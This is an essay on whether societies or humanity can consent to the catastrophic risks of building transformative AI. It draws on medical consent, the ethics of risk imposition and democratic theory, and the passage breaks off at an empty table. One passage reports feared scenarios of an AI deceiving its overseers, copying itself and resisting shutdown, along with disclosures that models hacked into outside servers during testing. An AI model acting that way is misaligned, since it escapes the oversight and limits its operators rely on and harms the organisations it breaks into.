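# Can Societies Meaningfully Consent to the Risks of Transformative AI?

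## What risk is being imposed, and what would count as consent to it?

Several companies are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of their leaders say the work carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. Very few people decide whether to take this risk, which almost everyone alive would bear. Philosophers call it "risk imposition" when someone's actions expose other people to a chance of harm. Most risk imposition is ordinary, such as driving a car. The debate about consent to AI is over whether a risk this large needs the permission of the people who bear it, and whether a society, or humanity as a whole, could give that permission.

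The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the taxi nears a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline, of course. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

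The two cases differ in three ways. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The potential harms and benefits of AI are also far larger, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and all the good the model might do instead of five minutes saved. Finally, the driver asked the passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

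Häggström thinks that all three differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver, but this is open to dispute for the odds and the stakes. An unknown probability may be lower than 1% as well as higher, though Häggström replies that developers have the burden of showing that it is low. Larger stakes make a gamble worse only if the possible loss has grown by more than the possible gain, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will deny that it has. The failure to ask permission counts against the company whatever the odds and the possible gain, unless the risk is too small to need anyone's permission or the company can earn the right to impose it in some other way.

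### The gamble as its builders describe it

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and global peace. He also writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to wield it.

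Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the main feared routes to catastrophe. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. An AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI could start improving AI faster than humans can follow, until the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control. Some researchers also worry about a slow version without any single disaster, in which machines outcompete people at work, in decision-making and as companions, until humans have little influence over their own societies.

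Small pieces of this have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. These break-ins fall far short of the end of civilisation, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

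People in the field use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In October 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). On 17 September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number in 2025 but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That same month Altman gave no figure but told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is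 OK.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is the chance of extinction by a deadline, while Amodei's is the chance of things going very badly, which could happen without everyone dying, and has no deadline. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that no one has a method for checking such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, gives 10% to 20% but says that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, experts estimated a 21.5% likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if business continues on its current path. That estimate is also a matter of judgement, and catastrophic harm is a lower bar than extinction.

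### If the risk is negligible

If the taxi driver had proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of killing everyone, Häggström would not have objected, since crossing any street is far more dangerous. Asking the passengers first would only have wasted their time. So if the catastrophic risk from AI is negligible, there is nothing to consent to, and some serious people think the industry has exaggerated that risk.

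Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, agrees that every estimate is a wild guess, but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, objects more to the framing than to the numbers. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and that journalists have assumed the makers of a technology must know best. James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the story benefits the builders, who become indispensable if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is inevitable and only they can keep it safe. Many people read Hubinger's estimate as marketing, since it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction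 from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

Ball and O'Sullivan give good reasons to discount what company leaders say about their own products, but suspicion about motives cannot justify cutting a risk estimate from 10% to 10⁻³⁰. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is not very reassuring either, because people expect somebody to be accountable for that risk. Lennard's point changes what people would be consenting to, but the question of consent remains, because nobody asked the neighbours of a data centre about superintelligence, and perhaps nobody asked them about the data centre.

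The driver's beliefs also matter. A driver who thinks a jump has a one-in-ten chance of killing the passengers, and jumps without telling them, has treated them badly even if there turns out to be no gap. But the sceptics are right that if good evidence showed the risk to be tiny, consent to it would no longer be required.

### The complaint that nobody asked

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the industry, makes the complaint at length in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their systems, while predicting that those systems may take everyone's job or destroy the world. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing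 that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it, and Torres asks why an AI company that makes a larger claim about its own product should be left alone.

Torres overstates Amodei's 25% figure by presenting it as the chance that AI "might kill everyone". Torres's argument still holds, because a much smaller chance of a much smaller disaster would be enough to stop the fertiliser.

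Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor in Johannesburg, makes a similar complaint in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent". Sidley wants a referendum but admits that he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. This is a bigger problem than he acknowledges, because permission has to be for something. "Do you agree to AI?" could cover a translation app or a machine that outthinks every human being, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the other.

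Torres complains that the companies did not ask people and that people would have said no. These complaints are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. If most people turned out to want superintelligence, the companies would still not have asked them. If the companies held a vote tomorrow and lost, only the second complaint would still apply. Poll results therefore matter a great deal to the second complaint but hardly at all to the first.

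### What makes consent valid

Medicine has the most developed account of what counts as consent to a risk. A patient's consent to an operation is valid only if the doctor has disclosed the relevant facts and the patient understands them, is competent to decide, decides voluntarily, and can refuse or withdraw consent.

Doctors need not disclose every risk, but they must disclose even an unlikely one if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. The UK Supreme Court held this in 2015 in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought the chance of lasting harm was very small, but the complication occurred, and the child has cerebral palsy. A 10% chance of human extinction passes the court's test, and so does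 a much smaller one. Yet Axios reported that millions of people learned only in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely estimate such a chance. In the same month, Amodei told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

Understanding a risk takes more than hearing the number. A patient may repeat "one in ten" and still believe that it cannot happen to her. With AI, the problem starts with what the speaker means by the number. Inside a lab, as Axios explains, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave a 10% chance of a crash before take-off, and it is not obvious which group has misunderstood the other.

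Competence is the ability to take in the information, weigh it and reach a decision. A delirious patient lacks it, and so does a small child, and then someone else must decide for them. Voluntariness rules out threats and manipulation. A patient who signs because her surgeon will otherwise stop treating her has not really agreed. Being ill, on the other hand, does not make her consent involuntary, even though it leaves her with few good options. (Where that leaves an office worker who uses a chatbot because all her colleagues do is a question about implied consent.)

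The remaining conditions for consent are being able to refuse and being able to withdraw. A patient can refuse an operation, or change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. If a taxi driver wants to jump a river, one passenger's refusal should be enough to stop him, but it is much less clear whether one person among eight billion could hold such a veto. The passengers can't withdraw once the taxi is in the air. If a failure of AI might be irreversible, a right to withdraw is worth having only while there is still time to stop.

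### Consent and its neighbours

People who say the public never agreed to AI may mean any of several things, and it helps to distinguish them.

Consent changes what another person is entitled to do. If you lend your neighbour your car, she may drive it away, but doing so without your permission would be theft. Acceptance is weaker than consent. A tenant who has stopped complaining about the piano upstairs has accepted the noise, but he hasn't given anyone permission to make it and may start complaining again. A public that has grown used to AI may have accepted it in this sense.

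Authorisation is permission from a body that is entitled to decide for a group, and it binds members who disagree. If the owners of a block of flats vote to replace the roof, an owner who voted against it still has to pay her share, because the owners' association has authorised the work even though she hasn't consented to it. Whether the association was entitled to authorise it is a question of legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision for others. This right doesn't depend on making good decisions. A referee has the right to award a penalty even when he gets the call wrong, and a spectator doesn't gain that right by seeing the play more clearly.

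An act can be morally justified without any of these. If you smash an absent neighbour's window to put out a fire in her kitchen, you have done the right thing, even though you had neither consent nor authorisation. Nor does valid consent make an act justified, since a patient can validly consent to an operation that no surgeon should perform.

Häggström ultimately asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which combines at least two demands. Strictly speaking, collective consent would need everybody's permission, whereas a democratic decision authorises an action over the objections of the people who lost the vote. An AI company might be able to get democratic authorisation while having no hope of getting everybody's permission.

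A company could try to answer Torres and Sidley in four ways. It could seek actual consent, as the driver did by turning round and asking. It could appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under specified conditions, whether or not anyone asks them. Passengers racing to a hospital might well want the driver to jump, and a driver with no time to ask could act on that. The company could give everyone affected a say, which in the driver's case includes the ship's crew, without promising any of them that their view will prevail. Or it could set consent aside and compare total benefits with total risks, like a driver who jumps if the minutes saved outweigh the lives at risk.

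## Can informed consent be extended from one patient to a whole population?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient with no medical expertise can veto an operation, even against the will of many physicians. If the same rule applied to AI, any one person could stop a company from building a system that might kill her. Anyone who defends such a rule has to show that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that eight billion people could hold this right without bringing ordinary life to a halt.

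### The right against risk

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with a game of Russian roulette. A puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never learns what happened. B is neither hurt nor frightened, but A has plainly wronged him. A bystander would have been justified in using force to stop A, and A's enjoyment of the game, however great, would not excuse it. Many philosophers conclude that we have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

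It is less obvious why a risk that never leads to harm should wrong anybody. In *Risk and Rights*, Klaus Steigleder (2012) discusses several answers. Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a kind of harm. Stephen Perry disagrees. If a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work will fall ill, he thinks that each man's constitution already determines whether he is one of them. The 25% describes the group and our ignorance, and is not a further harm to any one man. But Perry thinks that because we care so much about avoiding harm, we also have an interest in being secure against it, and that rights protect this interest too. John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks they matter mainly because they limit our autonomy. A woman who crosses a minefield unhurt, for example, had fewer safe paths open to her than she thought.

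All of these answers apply to the risk of extinction from AI. If anything, they apply more evenly than in Perry's factory, where three-quarters of the people escape harm, because extinction would kill everyone.

If people have a right against every risk, they need each other's permission for even ordinary activities. When A makes toast, there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour B, so A would need B's permission. A driver would need the permission of every pedestrian in town. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The right would also restrict the people it protects, since B would need A's permission to make toast.

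Robert Nozick, who thought that rights were close to absolute, tried to distinguish roulette from mining, driving and running trains on the grounds that these activities have value for society and are a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast would be nothing like roulette even if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a village could not excuse shooting at a random resident every summer by calling it a tradition. If Smith is right, showing that AI has become a normal part of office life does little to establish that companies may impose its risks.

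David McCarthy accepts that A infringes B's right by making toast, but denies that this is a problem. Like Judith Jarvis Thomson, he distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. If you will die without a drug that your neighbour keeps in her cupboard, and there is no time to ask her, you may take it. You infringe her right but don't violate it, because you have a good enough reason. On this view, drivers regularly infringe pedestrians' rights without doing anything wrong.

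Critics complain that McCarthy's view makes rights too weak to have much point, since wanting toast is enough to outweigh one. The view also implies that any AI project with any chance of catastrophe, however small, infringes eight billion rights. This seems to support the people who want to be asked, but a project can still go ahead without their permission if the reasons for it are strong enough, and a company that hopes to cure cancer has a much stronger reason than a man who wants toast.

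### Which risks need permission?

The obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, so that roulette needs B's permission but making toast does not. Smith tries out a threshold of one in 500,000. A 10% chance of extinction is 50,000 times higher, so if the estimates some AI company leaders give are anywhere near correct, the risk is far above the threshold and everyone has a complaint.

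It does worse with small probabilities. If A picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it, the chance that he shoots B is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. But nobody would let him pull the trigger for fun. An AI company that reduced its risk of killing everyone to one in 600,000 would be in the same position if it stood to gain only a slightly better chatbot.

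Thresholds also reward people for spreading a risk over more people. In an example of McCarthy's, A wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He could dump it in a pond he shares with B, who would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he could dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom would face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold is between these two numbers, using the pond infringes B's right, but using the river infringes nobody's. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is almost two in three.

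Extinction complicates this because everyone would die together. Suppose a different chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all one million people downstream, and otherwise does nothing. If the harm in McCarthy's river is death, each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of deaths, which is one. A threshold for individual risk therefore treats the two cases alike. People who think it is worse to lose a whole town than the same number of scattered strangers need something besides individual rights to explain why, and so do people who think human extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

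It also matters whether the threshold applies to each model or to AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that if a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would fall below half at the thirty-fifth release. To avoid this, the threshold would have to cover all AI development, but then no company could tell whether it had stayed below the threshold without knowing what its competitors were doing.

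Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, appeals to reciprocity instead. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, you and I endanger each other when we drive, without asking permission, but we both benefit from being able to drive.

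AI does not look much like this at present. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and notes that these roles can overlap. Most adults have all three roles in driving, if voting for the people who write traffic law counts as deciding. With frontier AI, everyone bears the risk, including the builders, but only a few people decide. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe, as Sam Altman would, but the farmer does nothing that puts Altman at a similar risk. AI's supporters can reply, perhaps rightly, that the farmer has more to gain than most, since he would get cheap medicine and a tutor for his children. Hansson's test could then permit even a small chance of killing everyone, but only if the arrangement included the farmer's share of the gains, which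 so far has only been forecast.

Smith proposes changing what we mean by a high risk. If A's toaster kills B, people will want to know how it happened, such as whether the wiring was faulty or why A didn't raise the alarm. If A's revolver kills B, nobody will ask, however many revolvers A was choosing from, because one of them had to contain the bullet. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation, and thinks we have a right that others not expose us to harms that would be among the normal results of what they do. On this account, roulette infringes the right whatever the odds, and making toast does not. It also fits our views about blame, since A would be fully responsible for the shooting but only partly responsible for a fire caused by faulty wiring.

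In a reply to a reader of his blog, Häggström writes that the situation as a whole points towards extinction as the "default outcome" of building superintelligence in the near future. If he is right, an AI catastrophe is like the bullet, because nobody would need a special explanation of why a machine cleverer than we are, with goals we didn't choose, pursued those goals at our expense. Someone who thinks that many separate safeguards would first have to fail will say that it is like the fire. On Smith's account, a company would have to settle which it is before taking any comfort from a low probability, which seems a fair thing to ask of people who build systems they do not fully understand.

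The account has an awkward consequence, though. Smith imagines a high fence along McCarthy's river, with trespassers facing prosecution. The chemical could then harm only someone who had climbed the fence, which would need explaining, so A might infringe nobody's right by dumping it, even if the chance that it harms somebody is still almost two in three. Similarly, an AI lab could surround its model with so many safeguards that any catastrophe would need a very unusual explanation, while the probability of one stayed at 10%. Very few people would accept that they had no complaint. Smith allows that we might have both rights, one against a high probability of harm and one against harm as a normal outcome, and for AI that combination looks better than either right alone. A company would then need permission unless catastrophe was both improbable and abnormal.

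### Eight billion vetoes

If a company does need permission, the next problem is how a whole population could give it. Hansson thinks informed consent makes sense between a company and an individual customer or employee, but he has three objections to seeking it from groups.

First, he doubts that anyone can say precisely who would be affected. This is a serious problem for a new airport, where the noise fades gradually from one street to the next. It mostly disappears for human extinction, which would affect everyone alive, although nobody can ask people who are not yet born. For lesser harms such as lost jobs, identifying who would be affected is again a serious problem.

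Hansson's objection about vetoes is harder to answer. If one person in a million refuses, a population of eight billion produces 8,000 vetoes. Making refusal rarer doesn't help much. If each person decided independently and had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, there would still be eight refusals on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 3,000. For an even chance of unanimity, the refusal rate would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion, or less than one expected refusal in the whole population. Some people would refuse because they misread the question or hoped to be bribed, not because they objected to the risk.

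An individual veto would block good projects as well as reckless ones. Häggström describes the dilemma. If everybody has a veto, the rule amounts to a prohibition on projects that affect many people, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. If people do not have vetoes, Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent, because individuals have lost the right to opt out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone to agree to superintelligence would be a "blanket prohibition", which "even I might say is a bit much". He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That is a reasonable request, but it gives up each person's right to opt out, which made consent so powerful in the hospital.

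The remaining objection is that consent comes too late in the process. A patient says yes or no to an operation her surgeon has already chosen. A company that asks the public for consent likewise presents a finished plan, and the public has no part in working out the alternatives. With AI, the alternatives may matter more than the plan. A person who would refuse to let a private company build superintelligence within five years might agree to narrow systems for medical research, or to the same project over fifty years under international control. If she can choose only between the company's plan and nothing, her refusal reveals very little about what she would accept. Real votes often offer even less choice. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011), a blog post, points out that voters very rarely get to decide on a particular policy separately.

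*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) addresses part of this with a formal model that derives a society's consent from the consent of its members. The model is meant only to rule out indefensible options, so several can pass. An option fails if too few people consent to it or if a clearly better one is available. Under a rule like this, a company could not get consent for a dangerous plan just by offering only a worse alternative, as long as someone had proposed a clearly better plan. However, the model drops the individual veto, so Hansson would say that it does not produce informed consent.

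The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the veto objection. He thinks vetoes have some uses even in collective decisions. Where they are inappropriate, he would give each person decision-making power according to how much she has at stake. For example, if other people can survive only by using land that means nothing to you, owning it doesn't entitle you to stop them. Varelius borrows a way of grading interests from work on the seriousness of crimes, and uses illustrative numbers to show how a group might weigh its members' gains and losses against each other.

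This works well for an airport. The family at the end of the runway gets more say than a man twenty miles away who dislikes planes, and nobody can hold up the project over something trivial. But extinction puts everyone's life at stake. If an interest in staying alive justifies a veto, all eight billion people have one, and Varelius again has to count individual refusals. If it justifies only a share of the decision, the shares are roughly equal, and the procedure is hard to distinguish from an ordinary vote.

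People who want AI development to continue may also have their lives at stake. A woman with motor neurone disease might reasonably think that fast AI progress is her only hope of a cure. Her interest in continuing matters as much as her neighbour's interest in stopping, and they cannot both have a veto. This conflict doesn't arise in a hospital, because a patient who turns down an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having it. Varelius is right that a group could weigh its members' interests fairly without giving anyone a veto, but either the woman or her neighbour would then have to live with a decision they had refused.

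### Does using a chatbot count as a yes?

Perhaps no vote is needed, because people have already shown what they accept. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines this idea in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, would also affect everyone on Earth.

Wong begins with explicit consent, where each person directly agrees to a decision. He thinks this is practically impossible to get from everyone whom geoengineering would affect, and strictly impossible to get from future generations. But he warns against concluding that the public cannot consent in any sense. He argues that researchers turn to explicit consent because they favour participatory democracy, where decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them take part. Someone who prefers representative democracy may think it enough for people to accept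 the institution that decides. This is a fair point, but it replaces consent to a risk with consent to an institution. So far, no institution has put the decision about superintelligence to its members.

Implied consent takes less effort to obtain. An observer infers it from what people did in a similar situation, for instance by checking that a new technology is no more dangerous than one they already accept. An observer can also infer people's attitude to risk from what they buy. Suppose an engineer calculates that a lifetime of driving carries a 1% chance of death. Since people drive anyway, he concludes that they would accept a 1% chance of death from AI.

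Wong objects that the engineer assumes a single objective measure makes the two risks comparable, although people may care about things it leaves out, such as whether their children would survive. The engineer also assumes that people would apply the values they act on as shoppers to a public decision, and that those values stay the same over time. Even if these assumptions were right, the engineer would be an expert deciding for other people by telling them what they had already agreed to, which Wong calls the charge of technocracy. The comparison also needs a probability for each technology, which nobody has for geoengineering or AI.

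The claim that using a chatbot amounts to consenting to the building of more powerful systems relies on the idea of implied consent. It has some appeal, because people subscribe voluntarily and could cancel if they objected. Their money helps pay for the next model, and many of them have heard the companies' leaders talk about catastrophe.

But agreeing to something does not mean agreeing to whatever follows from it. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, treats this as a central weakness of relying on consent for ethical justification. A patient who consents to a blood test has not consented to a laboratory learning everything it could from her blood. Similarly, a student who asks a chatbot to check his grammar has agreed only to have his grammar checked. Hansson's view that consent can hold between a company and a customer supports this limit, since the customer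 agrees to how the company will deal with her. A passenger who buys a train ticket accepts the risks of the journey, but she has not agreed to let the railway spend her fare on a nuclear-powered locomotive that might destroy the city.

Cancelling one subscription also will not affect whether a company builds its next model, so someone who thinks the project is terrible may still sensibly keep using the product. Her use shows only that she finds the product worth the price.

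An office worker may use a chatbot because all her colleagues do. Helen Hester, a professor at the University of West London, told Dazed that online platforms have become so much a part of work and social life that refusing them puts people at a disadvantage, and that people cannot meaningfully consent under that pressure. As it stands, this argument would also invalidate a sick patient's consent to surgery, since she too may be worse off if she refuses. But the surgeon did not make her ill, whereas a company that works to make its product indispensable helps create the pressure to use it. The company therefore has a much weaker case when it cites everyone's use of the product as proof that everyone agrees.

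Better procedures could solve some of these problems. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, propose that the law should require evidence that people understood what they were agreeing to, using the kind of questions that companies already set in online ethics training. An AI company could ask each new user to pass a short test on catastrophic risk, and then to say whether the company should carry on. This would be a great improvement on clicking through the terms of service, but it would only record the consent of users. If your neighbour passes the test and says yes, she accepts the risk for herself, but she has no power to accept it for you or for a farmer in Malawi who was never asked.

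### What a perfect poll would leave out

Even a poll with none of these faults would not amount to valid consent. That would be true even if every adult on Earth heard the question, understood it as well as anyone can, and answered honestly, and 99% said yes.

One reason is that nobody could tell the voters how likely a catastrophe is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or known only in part. Strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, since only things like fair dice have known odds, but some decisions are much more uncertain than others. An obstetrician who gives a 10% chance of a complication can draw on records of many births, while there are no records of superintelligences from which to estimate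 the odds of a catastrophe.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that experts make mistakes, and that for a layperson the chance of expert error may be the largest part of the risk. He imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse, and that would not be irrational. When the stakes rise, it makes sense to reopen questions we had treated as settled.

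The reader who wrote to Häggström also asked him for the calculation behind his double-digit estimate of the risk. Häggström refused, replying that he could easily improvise a model, but the uncertainties are so large that it would only add false precision. The reader was willing to accept a 1% risk of extinction for the potential benefits of superintelligence, and would seriously consider 20%. If he voted yes in the poll on condition that the risk is no higher than 1%, nobody could say whether he had consented, because nobody knows whether the risk is that low.

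People can consent to a risk they know little about, as long as there is a way to stop the exposure. For example, people volunteer for trials of drugs whose side effects nobody yet knows. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn discuss proposals to apply informed consent to new nanomaterials, whose dangers to the workers who handle them are poorly understood. A worker can consent to an unknown danger if her employer admits that it is unknown. She is protected because she can change jobs if she dislikes what she hears, and the factory can stop using the material if people start to fall ill.

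The 1% who voted no come to more than 50 million people, and they face the same danger from AI as everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes that assemblies of users should decide how companies may use personal data, admits that this erodes individual choice and suggests letting people opt out of an assembly's decision. That option is possible for data because a company can leave one person's data out of a collection, but no one can opt out of an extinction. The poll doesn't establish that the other 99% consented either, because it only records what they want. An employee who says yes to a pay cut that will happen whatever she says has not given permission for it, and the same is true of people who say yes to AI unless a no would have counted.

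People must also be able to change their minds. A volunteer can leave a drug trial when the first side effects appear. While a company still controls its AI systems, the public could in principle withdraw its permission and a government could order them turned off. This becomes impossible once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, or once a system can resist being shut down. People would have to refuse before that point, when they know least about what the system will do. Asking them again before each new step would help, since they could use what they had learned from the last one, but it would do nothing for the people who had voted no from the start.

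### Can a refusal be overruled?

All of this assumes that people are entitled to refuse. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, challenge that assumption in the debate about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics insist that nobody should use the technology without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak answer that consent is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. A major emitter is badly placed to forbid a remedy to countries that are suffering from its emissions.

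An objection should not always be enough to block a measure that protects others. For example, we would not let a man who had set fire to a building veto the use of hoses because he dislikes getting wet. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about ethnically divided states, where each community may have the power to block decisions that threaten its vital interests. It argues that a veto should have to pass a test of public justification that is fair to the interests of all communities, so a community's own view of what it needs is not enough.

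Pacaol and Tumulak show, at most, that it can be right to act without consent. Someone who overrules a refusal still lacks permission, just as the firefighters lack the arsonist's. Pacaol and Tumulak also move too easily from claims about countries to claims about people. A high-emitting country contains children, and adults who have never owned a car, and it is hard to see how they lost their right to refuse because of their neighbours' emissions. The test for vetoes also applies to both sides, so if people who refuse cannot be the only judges of their own interests, the people who want to overrule them cannot be either.

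Pacaol and Tumulak's argument works against polluters because they caused the problem. An AI company might use it to claim that people who block AI are responsible for the deaths of everyone AI would have cured, and so have no right to stand in the way. But the people who refuse superintelligence did not cause cancer. If the danger in question is the one from AI itself, the main contributors are the companies building it, so on this principle others may override the companies' refusal to stop.

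## Can a majority or a government consent for everyone?

Governments fluoridate drinking water, run compulsory pension schemes and change tax rates, even though some of the people affected would refuse if asked. An AI company that could never get permission from eight billion people individually might therefore hope to get it from a majority of voters or a government. That permission would have to bind the people who opposed it, and it is not obvious what gives a majority this power or whether the power extends to a risk of killing everyone.

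### How a group makes up its mind

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups are agents, with judgements of their own. In *Collective Wisdom*, List explains that to be an agent, a group must be able to form a joint judgement, which requires a procedure, such as a vote, that turns its members' opinions into one. A court with several judges has such a procedure, but a random crowd of pedestrians does not. Critics reply that only the members act, and that a group's "decision" is shorthand for what they do.

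If List and Pettit are right, a country or a company's board can decide to allow a dangerous AI project. Humanity looks more like the pedestrians. Someone who says that humanity has chosen to build superintelligence can only mean that some people are building it and nobody has stopped them.

Even if a country votes for the project by 60% to 40%, the 40% have not agreed to it. The decision may still bind them, just as the flat owner had to help pay for a roof she voted against.

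John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) explains how a vote could bind the people who lost it. Locke argues that people are naturally free, so nobody can come under political power without consenting. But anyone who joins a community agrees to accept the majority's decisions, unless the members have expressly agreed to require more than a majority. Locke says that a community that needed everyone's consent for every decision would break up almost as soon as it formed, because illness and business would keep some people away from the assembly and the rest would disagree.

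Locke also argues that a body must move where "the greater force carries it", which explains why majorities tend to win but not why they should. The mathematician Kenneth May offered a better argument in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he proved that only majority rule meets four conditions for choosing between two options. Majority rule handles any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, favours neither option, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Requiring two-thirds approval for a project, by contrast, favours the status quo. That can be reasonable where there is a presumption to overcome, as in a criminal trial. People who think there should be a presumption against risking extinction can therefore ask for more than a bare majority.

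The weak point in Locke's account is that hardly anyone chose to join a state the way the owner chose to buy her flat. Locke answers that people tacitly consent to a government by being in its territory, even if they are "barely travelling freely on the highway". Mack (2022), in *The Essential John Locke*, objects that every government in history would then seem to have had the consent of everyone within its borders.

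The best-known critic of this idea is the philosopher A. John Simmons, who devotes a chapter of *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) to tacit consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes his definition of consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. Silence can give this right, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. But nobody asks citizens whether they object to their government, and they could refuse only by moving to another country, whose government would also claim their consent. Moving wouldn't even let them escape a risk of human extinction.

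According to Morris (1995), in *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy*, Simmons concludes that few citizens have really consented and that most modern states lack moral legitimacy. If so, those states can't authorise a risky AI project on their citizens' behalf, but they can't tax them either. Few people will accept that. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that politics is about how to get along when consent is lacking, and C2G's *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* points out that no political process meant to bind people can give them all a right to opt out. Simmons has shown that a government shouldn't say its citizens have consented, so it may decide for them only if it has legitimacy from some other source.

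### Two ways to count the same votes

Even a legitimate vote may fail to produce a clear answer. Suppose three voting blocs of equal size are deciding whether a company may build a superintelligent system. They all agree that the company should go ahead only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1% and the benefits would justify a risk of that size.

| | Is the risk below 1%? | Would the benefits justify a risk below 1%? | Should the company proceed? |
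|---|---|---|---|
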